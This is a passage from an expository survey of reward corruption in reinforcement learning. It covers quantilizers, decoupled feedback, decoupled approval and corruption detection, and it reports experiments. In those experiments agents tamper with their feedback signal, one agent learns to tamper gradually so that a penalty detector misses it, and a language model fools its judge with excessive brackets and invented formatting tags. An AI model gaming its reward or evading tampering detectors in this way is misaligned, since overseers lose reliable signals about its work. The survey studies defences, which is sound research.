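(N − m + a)/a = 1 + (N − m)/a.

The chance of drawing a good state falls as a rises, so in the worst case all m corrupt states are on the list and none of the good ones are hidden. The chance is then N/(N + m). The original proof uses (N − m)/N, which is smaller because (N + m)(N − m) = N² − m² is less than N².

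Correcting the count gives a slightly better bound. The original proof counts the m corrupt states among the (1 − δ)|S| states it relies on, but in the worst case they are in addition to those states. With the same threshold of 1 − √p, the regret is at most 2√p/(1 + √p). This lowers the bound from 0.19 to 0.18 when 1% of states are corrupt, and from 0.53 to 0.48 when 10% are.

### The connection with Taylor's bound

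The state-sampling agent is a quantilizer in Taylor's sense, with states in place of actions. Its base distribution gives every state probability 1/|S|. The states in Sδ have total base probability q = |Sδ|/|S|, and the agent draws each of them with probability 1/|Sδ|, which is 1/q times its base probability.

Taylor's theorem limits the expected hidden cost to K/q, where K is the average hidden cost under the base distribution. If m states have an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and all other readings are correct, K is m/|S|. Dividing by q gives m/|Sδ|, the chance of drawing a corrupt state. The average observed reward on the list is at least

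δ(1 − m/|Sδ|) + m/|Sδ|,

since the sound states contribute at least δ each and the corrupt ones 1 each. Subtracting the hidden cost leaves δ(1 − m/|Sδ|), the same guarantee as before. Taylor's version assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so it doesn't cover good states with readings that are too low. The count in the previous subsection takes care of those.

With Taylor's quantilizer, designers choose q directly, which fixes the highest probability ratio in advance. In Everitt and colleagues' version they choose δ instead, and q depends on how many states qualify. In an easy environment, a reasonably large number of states must qualify. In other environments, only one may qualify, as in the flat with δ = 0.9, and the agent then becomes a maximiser without any change to its settings.

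The reason for trusting the base distribution is different too. Taylor's base distribution might come from human choices, which seldom include disasters. A uniform distribution over states is trustworthy only because the designers assume that few states are corrupt, and whether that holds depends on how they divide the environment into states. If the robot's map treats the kitchen as one state but divides the bathroom into 20 floor tiles, all within range of the shower, the bathroom gets 20 places on the list and the kitchen gets one. Finer detail does no harm if it multiplies sound and corrupt states equally, for example when each state also records whether it is day or night.

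### Why a random draw helps

Acting at random can improve a worst-case guarantee. Everitt and colleagues compare this with Quicksort, a common method for sorting a list. Quicksort picks one item, splits the remaining items into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and sorts each part in the same way. This is usually fast, with a number of steps proportional to n log n for n items. But if the method always picks the first item, a list that is already in order takes about n² steps, because every split leaves one part empty. Shuffling the list beforehand makes sorting fast on average for every list, though an unlucky shuffle can still be slow.

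The ten rooms have the same structure. If an agent always chooses the same room, that room is the worst one in some environment. When the agent chooses at random among many rooms, a fixed set of corrupt rooms can include only a few of the rooms it might choose. The guarantee holds for each environment separately, but only on average over the agent's random choices.

A quantilizer loses its advantage over a maximiser if corruption is independent of observed reward. The state with the highest observed reward would then be no likelier to be corrupt than any other, and a maximiser would do at least as well as a quantilizer. In the motivating cases, however, a maximiser chooses corrupt states because their observed reward is falsely high, as with the shower's false reading of 1.

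Drawing a state at random also fails if the agent's choice can affect which states are corrupt. Suppose the robot measures dirt with an optical sensor, and grime builds up on the lens wherever the robot stays for long. Whichever room it draws will eventually appear spotless, even if it is dirty. Someone trying to exploit the robot could have the same effect by waiting to see where it settles and then tampering with the signal. The proof rules out both cases by assuming that the corruption function never changes, so the set of corrupt states is fixed before the agent draws.

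### Randomness over actions is not enough

Many reinforcement learning agents already act at random some of the time. A common rule, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Another, softmax, always chooses at random but gives a higher probability to actions with a higher estimated value. Everitt and colleagues use a small example to show that neither rule offers a comparable guarantee.

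The example has two states. The good state has an observed and true reward just below 1, say 0.99. The corrupt state has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Suppose the agent has 100 actions. From either state, one action leads to the good state and the other 99 lead to the corrupt one.

An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 goes to the corrupt state whenever it takes the action with the highest estimated value, and 99 times out of 100 when it acts at random, so it spends 99.9% of its time there. Raising ε to 1, so that every action is random, reduces this only to 99%. A softmax agent also spends at least 99% of its time in the corrupt state, because the one good action has the lowest estimated value and so can't get a higher probability than any of the other 99. Both agents do worse with more actions. With a threshold of 0.5, the state-sampling agent includes both states in its list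 and picks each with probability 1/2, which gives an expected true reward of 0.495.

Under both rules, the chance of ending up in a state depends on how many actions lead there. A quantilizer over actions would have the same problem if its base distribution were uniform, because 99% of that distribution would lead to the corrupt state, and no choice of q could give the good action a probability above 1%. The state-sampling agent counts each state once, however many actions lead to it. This helps a lot here because one of the two states is good, but it would help little if there were 99 corrupt states and one good one.

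### The gridworld test

Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. In separate versions of the test, one, two or four other tiles are goals with a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles have a reward of 0.1, and walking into a wall gives 0. At each step the agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. The environment never resets, so an agent that finds a good tile can stay there.

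The experiments compared the quantilizer with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns to estimate the long-run value of each action in each state. One was ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, and the other used softmax. The quantilizer ran with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, where 0.8 is the recommended value of 1 − √(1/25). Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps.

The formula with the square root doesn't apply to the grid, because the grid is not an easy environment in the theorem's sense. At least half the tiles would need a true reward of 0.5 or more, and even the four-goal version has only four such tiles. The earlier bound, which uses the actual length of the list, still applies. All three thresholds are between 0.1 and 0.9, so the list always consists of the corrupt tile and the goals. With g goals, a uniform draw therefore has an expected true reward of 0.9 × g/(g + 1). The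 table compares this prediction with the average true reward per step in the experiment.

| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε-greedy | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Prediction for a uniform draw | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

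Observed and true reward differ only on the corrupt tile, where the difference is 1, so the gap between an agent's average observed and average true reward equals the share of time it spent there. In the one-goal version, ε-greedy Q-learning spent about 91% of its time on the corrupt tile, and softmax about 64%. Softmax has a lower observed reward than the other agents in every version, at about 0.67, so its extra randomness lowers its reward considerably without keeping it off the corrupt tile.

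With two and four goals, the quantilizer's results fit the prediction. The averages vary across thresholds, but the largest departure, at two goals and δ = 0.8, is about two standard errors. The observed rewards also fit. With four goals they are between 0.915 and 0.926, and the expected value for a uniform draw is 0.92. Q-learning has almost the same observed reward, 0.924, so someone watching only the reward signal could not tell that the quantilizer gets about 80 times as much true reward.

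Rewards vary widely between runs. With four goals, the standard deviation across runs is between 0.32 and 0.39, close to the 0.36 expected if the robot draws one tile and stays there. About four in five such runs earn nearly 0.9 per step, and the rest earn almost nothing. An owner with a single robot would get one of these outcomes, not the average. Drawing a new tile every thousand steps would even out the reward over time without changing its expected value, but the robot would then almost certainly visit the corrupt tile eventually. Redrawing therefore makes sense if a corrupt state merely wastes time, but not if one visit can do lasting damage. The initial exploration carries the same risk, since the robot visits every state before it draws.

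With one goal, the true reward should be about 0.45 at every threshold, but it falls from 0.378 to 0.133 and then 0.049 as δ rises. The first shortfall could be chance, but the other two figures are more than ten standard errors too low. They are also below the theoretical guarantee of δ/2 for one goal and one corrupt tile, which is 0.25 at δ = 0.5 and 0.4 at δ = 0.8. The agent should spend 50% of its time on the corrupt tile, but it spends 46%, 81% and 93% at the three thresholds.

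The observed reward at δ = 0.2 is also oddly low. It averages 0.838, but an agent that stayed on either of the listed tiles would observe at least 0.9. The agent must have spent about 12 to 14% of its time elsewhere, far more than a short exploration phase in a million steps would explain.

Everitt and colleagues give no reason for these results. They report that having more than one goal greatly improves the quantilizer's true reward, but a uniform draw would raise it only from 0.45 to 0.60. Most of the increase they found at the two higher thresholds comes from the unexplained shortfall with one goal. The conference version covers only the four-goal test, where the shortfall does not appear. They ran the experiments in AIXIjs, a program for running reinforcement learning agents in a web browser. Aslanides's paper *AIXIjs* lists Q-learning among the program's agents but does not mention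 the quantilizer, so it does not explain the shortfall either.

Since the same two tiles pass all three thresholds, δ should have made no difference. Either the program did not draw uniformly from the tiles above the threshold, or the published figures contain a mistake. The program may have compared δ with an estimate of each tile's long-run value instead of its reward. A tile's long-run value depends on its distance from the rewarding tiles, so different thresholds could then admit different tiles. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the results with two and four goals came out as predicted.

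## Sampling among policies when many reach the same corrupt state

Drawing a state at random works only if the agent can stay there, and in most tasks it can't. The boat scores only by moving between targets, and a delivery robot earns reward only by arriving somewhere. Steady reward in such tasks comes from a way of moving around, so the obvious extension is to draw a policy instead of a state. The agent would estimate every policy's average observed reward, then follow one chosen uniformly at random from those that average at least δ. Everitt and colleagues reject this extension because many of those policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state.

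### Ninety routes to one room

Suppose a robot can settle in any of ten rooms. One room is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The other nine have an observed and true reward of 0.9. The building has 90 routes to the corrupt room but only one route to each of the others. (The robot can stay put here, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The same thing happens when the policies are loops.)

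Under each policy, the robot takes one route and then stays in the room it reaches. The long-run average depends only on that room, so the 90 policies that end in the corrupt room have an average observed reward of 1, and the other nine have 0.9. With any threshold up to 0.9, all 99 policies are on the list. The robot then ends up in the corrupt room with probability 90/99, or about 91%, and its expected true reward is 9/99 × 0.9, or about 0.08. With a higher threshold, only those 90 policies remain, and the robot's true reward is 0. If the robot drew one of the ten rooms instead of one of the 99 policies, its expected true reward would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

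If 900 routes led to the corrupt room, drawing among policies would give less than 0.01, while drawing among rooms would still give 0.81. Both cases have one corrupt state, so limiting the number of corrupt states does not limit the share of high-reward policies that depend on them.

Such lopsided numbers arise easily. On the grid of 25 tiles from the previous section, a policy that always takes the same action on the same tile assigns one of five actions to each tile, so there are 5²⁵ such policies, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. To follow a particular path of d steps and then stay at the end, a policy needs the right action on d + 1 tiles, so one policy in 5^(d+1) does this. One policy in 25 therefore steps straight onto a corrupt tile next to the start and stays there, while only one in 3,125 takes the direct path to a goal four steps away in a straight line and stays there. Detours add to both counts,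 but a uniform draw still tends to favour tiles near the start, whatever their true reward.

### Why Taylor's theorem still holds

Drawing uniformly among the listed policies is quantilization with a uniform base distribution over policies, so Taylor's bound of K/q on the expected hidden cost applies. The average hidden cost K over the 99 policies is 90/99, or about 0.91, and q is 1 because all of them pass the threshold. The average observed reward is about 0.99, and subtracting 0.91 gives 0.08, which is exactly what the robot earns. The theorem holds but guarantees very little reward, because the base distribution already leads to the corrupt room most of the time.

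The problem can be harder to see when most policies are mediocre. Suppose another 901 policies wander around the building for an observed and true reward of 0.1. Then K is only 0.09, but the 99 high-scoring policies are the top 9.9% of the base distribution, so K/q is again about 0.91. The quantilizer earns an average true reward of 0.08, while a robot that picked any of the 1,000 policies at random would earn about 0.10.

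Sampling among the rooms means using a different base distribution, in which each room has probability 1/10 and the 90 routes to the corrupt room divide that 1/10 among them. K is then 0.1, and the theorem guarantees 0.81. A uniform distribution over policies has no comparable justification, because the number of ways to reach a state is not evidence of its true reward.

### Giving each state one place on the list

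Everitt and colleagues repair the method by making the policies on the list depend on different states for their reward. They assume that every stationary policy, meaning one whose choice depends only on the current state, has a long-run state-visit distribution that is the same wherever the agent starts. Let d_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s. The state's contribution to the policy's value is

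c_π(s) = d_π(s) R̂(s).

Added up over all states, the contributions equal the policy's average observed reward.

A set of n states is value-supporting for a policy if each state contributes at least δ/n to the policy's average observed reward, so that the set as a whole contributes at least δ. The set need not include every state the policy visits, or even every state that gives it reward.

The agent first estimates the contributions for every stationary policy. It then chooses value-supporting sets, no two of which share a state, and pairs each with a policy that the set supports. It chooses the sets to cover as many states as possible. Finally, it draws a state uniformly from the covered states and follows the policy paired with the set containing that state. If no value-supporting set exists, δ is too high and the agent reports failure.

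In the building with ten rooms and δ = 0.9, each of the 90 policies that lead to the corrupt room gets all its reward there, so the corrupt room alone is the only value-supporting set for each of them. Because sets in the collection can't overlap, only one of the 90 policies can be on the list. The collection has ten sets of one room each, and the robot's expected true reward is 0.81, the same as if it had drawn a room.

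Everitt and colleagues present the general agent as including the simpler state-sampling agent as a special case, but this conflicts with the assumption about starting points. In an easy environment, where the agent can stay in any state, a policy of always staying put spends all its time in its starting state, which the assumption forbids. The conflict matters little, because the proof only uses the long-run averages of the policies the agent might choose. A policy such as "go to the kitchen and stay there" has the same long-run average from any starting point.

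### The proof

The bound has the same form as the one for drawing states. Let nᵢ be the number of states in the i-th chosen set, mᵢ the number of those that are corrupt, and n the sum of the nᵢ. Since no state is in two sets, the mᵢ add up to at most m.

Each sound state in set i contributes at least δ/nᵢ of observed reward, and in a sound state this is also true reward. Everything else the policy visits has a true reward of at least 0. The policy's average true reward is therefore at least

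(nᵢ − mᵢ) × δ/nᵢ.

The agent follows this policy with probability nᵢ/n. Multiplying by this probability cancels nᵢ and leaves (nᵢ − mᵢ) × δ/n. Adding up over all sets gives an expected true reward of at least δ(1 − m/n). The best policy earns at most 1 per step, so the long-run regret is at most

1 − δ(1 − m/n).

The cancellation explains why the agent must choose larger sets with proportionally higher probability. Suppose one set has a single state, another has nine, and one of the ten states is corrupt. If the agent chose between the two policies with equal probability, an adversary could corrupt the single state and reduce the guarantee to δ/2. If the agent instead chooses in proportion to set size, the guarantee is 0.9δ whichever state is corrupt. When the single state is corrupt, the agent avoids that policy with probability 0.9. When one of the nine is corrupt, the agent follows the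 affected policy with probability 0.9 but loses only a ninth of the guaranteed reward there.

The sets must be disjoint because the mᵢ are added up. If the same corrupt state could be in 90 sets, the sum would count it 90 times, and the bound would fail in the same way that drawing uniformly among the routes does.

### Loops and long journeys

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a policy that loops through four states with observed rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, spending a quarter of its time in each. The second and fourth states each contribute 1/4, so together they form a value-supporting set for δ = 1/2. If one of the two is corrupt and this is the only set, the guarantee is 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/4. This equals the policy's true average reward if the corrupt state has a true reward of 0.

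The definition works best when a policy's reward comes evenly from several states. The highest δ a set of states can support is the number of states in it times the smallest contribution from any of them. If two states contributed 0.4 and 0.1, the pair would support only δ = 0.2, even though the policy's average reward is 0.5. The first state alone would support δ = 0.4, but a set of one state gives no protection if that state is corrupt.

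A more serious weakness appears when the agent spends most of its time travelling. Suppose a delivery robot's round takes 100 steps and includes two stops with an observed reward of 1, while every other step has a reward of 0. Each stop contributes 0.01 to the average reward, so δ can be at most 0.02. If at most one stop is corrupt, the guaranteed true reward is 0.01 and the bound on regret is 0.99. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is weak in such environments, but point out that it still guarantees regret below 1 under mild assumptions.

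Having more rounds to choose from reduces the possible loss by more than this bound shows. If the robot can choose among 50 rounds that serve different pairs of stops, the sets cover 100 states, and with one corrupt stop the guaranteed reward per step rises from 0.01 to 0.0198. The bound on regret only falls from 0.99 to 0.98, because the proof compares the robot with an imaginary policy that earns 1 at every step. Designers who know that no round can be faster can replace the 1 with 0.02, the most that any policy could earn. The regret is then at most 0.0002 per step, or 1% of the best possible reward, whereas with only one round it could be half.

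Everitt and colleagues also speculate about the boat race. Circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than finishing the race, so they expect that a quantilizer could give up about that much observed reward and then choose from a large range of winning policies. The general agent's protection depends more on the number of targets than on the number of winning policies. Most winning policies hit the same targets along the course, so their value-supporting sets overlap and few can be on the list together. If the course had 30 targets outside the lagoon, all contributing equally to a winning policy, and the lagoon had three, the agent would race with probability 30/33 and circle with probability 3/33, provided both policies met the threshold.

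This calculation counts each target as one state. If each target were divided into several states, small variations of the circle could have value-supporting sets that don't overlap. Using these sets solves the problem of many routes leading to one corrupt state, but not the problem of one exploit spread over many states.

### Too costly to run

Everitt and colleagues present the general agent for theoretical purposes only. Estimating the value of every policy takes extreme amounts of data and memory, and choosing the sets takes too much computation. They leave a practical approximation to future research.

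An agent can avoid some of the data collection. Once it has learned the observed reward of each state and the transition probabilities, it can calculate a policy's contributions without following it. On the grid, that means learning 25 rewards and the effects of five actions on each tile instead of trying 3 × 10¹⁷ policies. The computation is harder to avoid, because choosing non-overlapping sets that cover as many states as possible is a form of set packing, which no known method solves quickly in every case. An agent could settle for a good collection of sets instead of the largest one, and the bound would still hold with a smaller n.

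### Learning about a state from elsewhere

The other remedy is to find out which states are corrupt. One way is the cross-checking from the previous section, which Everitt and colleagues formalise as decoupled feedback. In state s, the agent receives a report about the reward of a randomly chosen state s′. The report is blank if s reveals nothing about s′. A corrupt state may give false reports about any state, including itself, and at most m states are corrupt.

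The smallest example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. The agent receives the same reports from both states: the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. Either report could be false only if both states were corrupt, so the agent knows that both are true. An ordinary agent would also observe 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, but it would observe each state's reward only from that state. It could rule out only the case where the first state is worth 1 and the second 0, because that would require both states to be corrupt.

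The same reasoning explains why the condition in the previous section requires more than 2m reports of a state's reward when none comes from a secured state. If m + 1 states report the same reward, at least one of them is sound, so that reward must be correct. With 2m + 1 reporting states, at least m + 1 are sound, so at least m + 1 will always report the same reward.

An agent can then learn all the true rewards by walking at random until it has received a report about every state from every state. Everitt and colleagues prove that this takes at most 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps in expectation, where |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and D is the largest expected number of steps between any two states when the agent follows the fastest policy between them. For the grid of 25 tiles, D is 8 and the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. The bound is so large because the proof relies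 on a random walk happening to take the right steps. A robot that went to each tile and waited there would need only about 2,400 steps on average to receive every report.

Once the agent knows the true rewards, it faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which the UCRL2 algorithm solves with a regret per step that falls towards zero. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that the regret per step of the Bayesian agent from the previous section also falls towards zero. If it stayed above zero in even one possible environment, the agent's expected regret would eventually exceed that of the policy that first learns the rewards and then runs UCRL2. This is impossible, because no policy has a lower expected regret than the Bayesian agent.

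### Which kinds of feedback are enough

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state is observed only from itself, so the condition is met only when there is no corruption. Everitt and colleagues compare this with three alternatives. In one of them, the agent learns from stories and could hear about almost any state from many different states, which makes a majority realistic. In another, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully, and the agent could receive these evaluations in the laboratory, where the designers have secured the signal.

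The third alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a borderline case. The agent infers the reward from a person's actions, which mostly give information about states a few steps away, so there may be too few observers to outweigh the corrupt ones.

To show how this can fail, Everitt and colleagues describe two states and a person who prefers one of them. In the second state, the agent always perceives the person as trying to stay, but half the time the two of them end up in the first state anyway. Either the person wants to stay and succeeds only half the time, or the person wants to leave and succeeds half the time, but the agent's sensors misread every attempt. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the person's actions in the first state can't show which is right because they have no effect there. An agent that considers faulty sensors unlikely will stay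 in the second state, and if it is wrong, its regret is as high as possible. Since this failure takes a much more elaborate set-up than a false reward reading, Everitt and colleagues suggest that such agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

The majority argument assumes that a report's errors depend on where the agent is, not on which state the report describes. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor but not for the boat race, where the game awards points for the lagoon's targets, so every accurate report of the score would repeat the mistake. Similarly, a person who misjudges a state will misjudge it in every report. Everitt and colleagues accept that biased evaluations and irrational behaviour need different assumptions.

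### Asking about one action while taking another

A later paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), applies decoupling to actions. It considers an agent that can interfere with any signal it learns from. A person scores the agent's actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest score. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks for a score for the other, and learns only from that score.

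Suppose the agent can do useful work, which the person scores at 1, or press a button that adds 10 to the next score, which the person scores at 0. If the agent is scored on the action it has just taken, it gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. If it instead draws the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, the button is equally likely to be active whichever action it asks about. Both average scores rise by the same amount, so working stays ahead by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that the agent's average learning step is then the same as it would be without interference.

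The proof assumes the interference adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about. This assumption fails if an action can raise only its own score, for example by persuading the person that it was good. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings, though they suspect a weaker one would be enough.

Experiments tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback signal, and the agent can push or carry the blocks. An episode counts as tampering if the observed signal differs from the true one by more than 10 at any point. The table gives results for the Unlock Door task, where the agent should gather small apples and then unlock a door to reach a large one. The policy-gradient agents directly increase the probability of actions with good scores.

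| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward signal | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure signal gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Much of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning comes from approval, because an agent that considers only the score of its next action has no reason to seek out the blocks and tampers only when it comes across them. Decoupling removes much of the remaining tampering. The scores came from a network trained with the secure signal, so the experiment does not test whether a person could judge actions that the agent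 never takes. The results are also averages of only two training runs.

### Corrupt rewards that stand out

Even without a second source of feedback, a corrupt state can still be detected if its reward is very different from the rewards of nearby states. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) shows that a corrupt reward MDP is solvable if the corruption is "spiky" enough in this sense.

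The method requires a distance between states and a limit L on how fast true reward can change with distance. Two states at distance x can then differ in true reward by at most Lx. If their observed rewards differ by more, at least one of the states must be corrupt. The excess over Lx measures the conflict between them, and a state's total violation is the sum of its conflicts with all other states.

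Suppose seven tiles in a row have true rewards of 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.7, and L is 0.1 per tile. The third tile is corrupt and has an observed reward of 1. This differs from the second tile's reward by 0.8, which exceeds the limit of 0.1 and gives a conflict of 0.7. The third tile's total violation is 2.3. No sound tile has a total above 0.7, because sound tiles conflict only with the third.

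The algorithm ranks the states by total violation and marks them as corrupt from the top down until the remaining states no longer conflict. On the seven tiles, it marks the third and stops. This works in general if true reward respects the limit L, every corrupt state conflicts with at least one sound state, and every corrupt state has a higher total violation than any sound one. The last assumption ensures that the algorithm reaches all the corrupt states before any sound one. It can't stop early, because a remaining corrupt state would still conflict with a sound state. It stops once it has marked all the corrupt states, because sound states respect L and so don't conflict with each other.

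These assumptions get around the no-free-lunch theorem. If true reward changes smoothly, so does its mirror image, but nearly all the tiles in the mirror image would have false readings that agree with their neighbours instead of standing out. The third assumption excludes that case. Designers need to know L and have a suitable distance, but they don't need to know m.

After finding the corrupt states, the agent can use a standard learning algorithm with the false rewards removed. Mancuso and colleagues prove a regret bound that they call weak, and show that the agent does as well as possible if some optimal policy avoids the corrupt states. A simple way to see this is to give each corrupt state the lowest reward that its sound neighbours allow. If the nearest sound state is at distance x, the corrupt state's true reward is at most 2Lx higher than this. The agent therefore loses at most 2Lx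 per step, where x is the distance for the most isolated corrupt state, and it loses nothing if some optimal policy avoids the corrupt states.

Mancuso and colleagues tested the algorithm in two small gridworlds, Corners and OnTheWay, where it detected the corrupt states and the agent learned the optimal policy. The version for an agent that is still exploring needs a stronger form of the third assumption, because the agent can compare only the states it has seen.

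The method fails when corruption covers a whole area. Suppose the last four of the seven tiles all have an observed reward of 1. The three uncorrupted tiles then each have a total violation of 1.8, while the last three tiles have totals of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9. The algorithm would discard all the uncorrupted tiles and keep at least three of the corrupt ones. It can also make mistakes when true reward changes abruptly, such as at the finish line of a race or the top of a staircase.

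Uesato and colleagues warn that methods of this kind leave an agent with an incentive to tamper if the detector has any loophole. They trained a neural network to recognise tampering in the apple-collecting world, and it detected every episode with tampering by a standard agent it had not been trained on. They then used it during training to penalise a new agent and to end episodes. The new agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time. Their detector was not designed specifically to find spikes, but a gradual change like this could also get past one that is.

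### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for language models that relies on a similar smoothness assumption but does not try to mark individual errors. It treats a model's whole answer as one action, and a second model or an automatic check gives that answer an observed reward. If similar answers have similar true rewards, a large jump in observed reward between two of them must be an error.

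They turn this into a lower bound on the inaccuracy of the reward. Suppose that answers within distance x can differ in true reward by at most Lx, and that a share P of the pairs of answers drawn from the model are this close but differ in observed reward by more than J, where J is greater than Lx. The measure of inaccuracy is the loss when the rewards are used to predict which of two answers people prefer. This loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

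2(σ(J) − σ(Lx))² × P,

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. Training should therefore favour regions where few pairs have such jumps. To achieve this, Ackermann and colleagues penalise the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the average observed reward changes as training adjusts the model.

One experiment trained two small versions of the language model Qwen 2.5 on school-level maths problems, with another small model judging the answers. The larger version solved 37.5% of the test problems before training. Its accuracy fell to 1.9% after training without any safeguard, but rose to 55.5% with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model and to 67.8% with the gradient penalty. Without a safeguard, the smaller version learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags.

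The theory covers continuous actions with a natural distance between them, and such a distance is hard to define for written answers. In maths, changing a single digit can make a correct answer wrong, so the true reward may not be smooth. The gradient penalty also doesn't prevent training from settling in a broad, flat region where the observed reward is wrong throughout. Ackermann and colleagues did not encounter this in their experiments, but they warn that in such a case the penalty could cause reward hacking instead of preventing it.

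## Imitating the highest-scoring demonstrations

Everitt and colleagues' agents must visit every state, including corrupt ones, before they can choose. Recordings of people doing the task make this exploration unnecessary. Carey ranks the recorded trajectories by observed reward, keeps the top fraction q, and trains a neural network to imitate them. The base distribution is human behaviour, as in Taylor's proposal, but each draw is a whole episode. In principle, the limit of 1/q on the probability ratio then applies to the whole episode instead of multiplying with each move.

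### The robust reward problem

Carey splits the true value of an action into an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward I(a), which they left out:

R(a) = R̂(a) + I(a).

The explicit reward is the observed reward. The implicit reward is the negative of the hidden cost, but it can also be positive, when an action is better than it looks. In a task with many steps, an "action" is a whole policy, and both rewards are totals for an episode.

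A robust reward problem consists of the available actions, the explicit reward, the distribution B of human demonstrations, and a set of possible implicit rewards. The agent chooses a probability for each action, and an adversary then picks the worst implicit reward in the set. If the adversary could pick any implicit reward, no agent would have a guarantee, so Carey requires the average implicit reward under B to be at least −K. This reflects the idea that a teacher who leaves something out of the reward must demonstrate it properly. For example, a driving instructor who never mentions pedestrians should still avoid hitting them when demonstrating.

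The best strategy depends on what else the designers know about the hidden errors.

### Three kinds of hidden error

If errors can only hurt, I(a) is never above 0. This is Taylor's setting, where a quantilizer has the best guarantee. Carey extends the result to hidden benefits of up to some amount b. The quantity b − I(a) is then never negative, so the limit of 1/q applies to it. Its average under B is at most b + K, so its average under the quantilizer is at most (b + K)/q. The quantilizer's expected true value is therefore at least

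expected observed value − K/q − b(1 − q)/q.

The last term covers hidden benefits that the quantilizer may lose. MIRI reported this weakness for settings where ordinary actions can do great harm or great good. With K = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 when there are no hidden benefits, but 1 when they can be as large as 0.1.

Now suppose that no action is overrated by more than c, while hidden benefits have no limit. An optimiser, which takes the top-scoring action, is guaranteed at least that action's observed value minus c. An imitator is guaranteed at least the average observed value minus K. A quantilizer has a worse guarantee than the optimiser if it leaves out even one demonstrated action. The adversary can give that action a benefit large enough to keep the average hidden effect under B at −K, while giving every other action the full loss c. The quantilizer then loses c,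 as the optimiser might, but its observed value is lower to begin with.

Carey's proof for other strategies treats each one as a mixture of plain imitation and something else. The strategy's worst case is at most a weighted average of the imitator's and the optimiser's guarantees, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. As printed, the theorem puts every strategy's worst case below both guarantees, which is false whenever they differ. The practical conclusion that designers should either optimise or imitate still stands.

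When neither losses nor benefits have a limit, only imitation has a guarantee. Any other agent takes some action more often than people do and another less often. The adversary can attach a loss to the more frequent action and a benefit to the less frequent one so that they cancel on average under B. If each contributes an amount x in size to that average, an agent that takes the harmful action twice as often as people do and the beneficial one half as often gets −2x + x/2, a loss of 1.5x. The adversary can make x, and therefore the loss, arbitrarily large.

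The table applies these results to the earlier example, in which 1% of the base distribution has an observed value of 1, 19% has 0.9 and 80% has 0.1, with K = 0.01. Each entry is the average true value that the agent is guaranteed to get.

| Possible hidden errors | Draw from the top 1% | Draw from the top 20% | Imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of any size, no benefits | 0 | 0.855 | 0.251 |
| Losses up to 0.5, benefits of any size | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.251 |
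| Losses and benefits of any size | None | None | 0.251 |

In the middle row, the adversary can bring the quantilizer down to 0.405 by making each ordinary action only about 0.11 better than it looks and each action in the top fifth 0.5 worse. So designers who rely on quantilization need to be confident that their reward doesn't undervalue ordinary behaviour, even slightly. Such confidence is plausible when the reward omits only a few prohibitions, but much less so for an open-ended task.

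### Three games with altered rewards

Carey tested the idea in three standard environments after changing the reward that the agent receives.

| Game | Observed reward | True reward | Recordings | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right at each step | −1 per step until the finish | 901 | 90 | 9 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance travelled | 3,835 | 384 | 38 |
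| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | 38 | 4 |

In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed between two hills to reach a flag on the right. Carey played all 901 games himself. He and a student volunteer recorded the trajectories for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in about four hours. His separate counts for the two players, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735. The pinball games come from a public collection of human play. A player can trap the ball between two bumpers and nudge the table to keep it bouncing there indefinitely, a trick that the true reward penalises.

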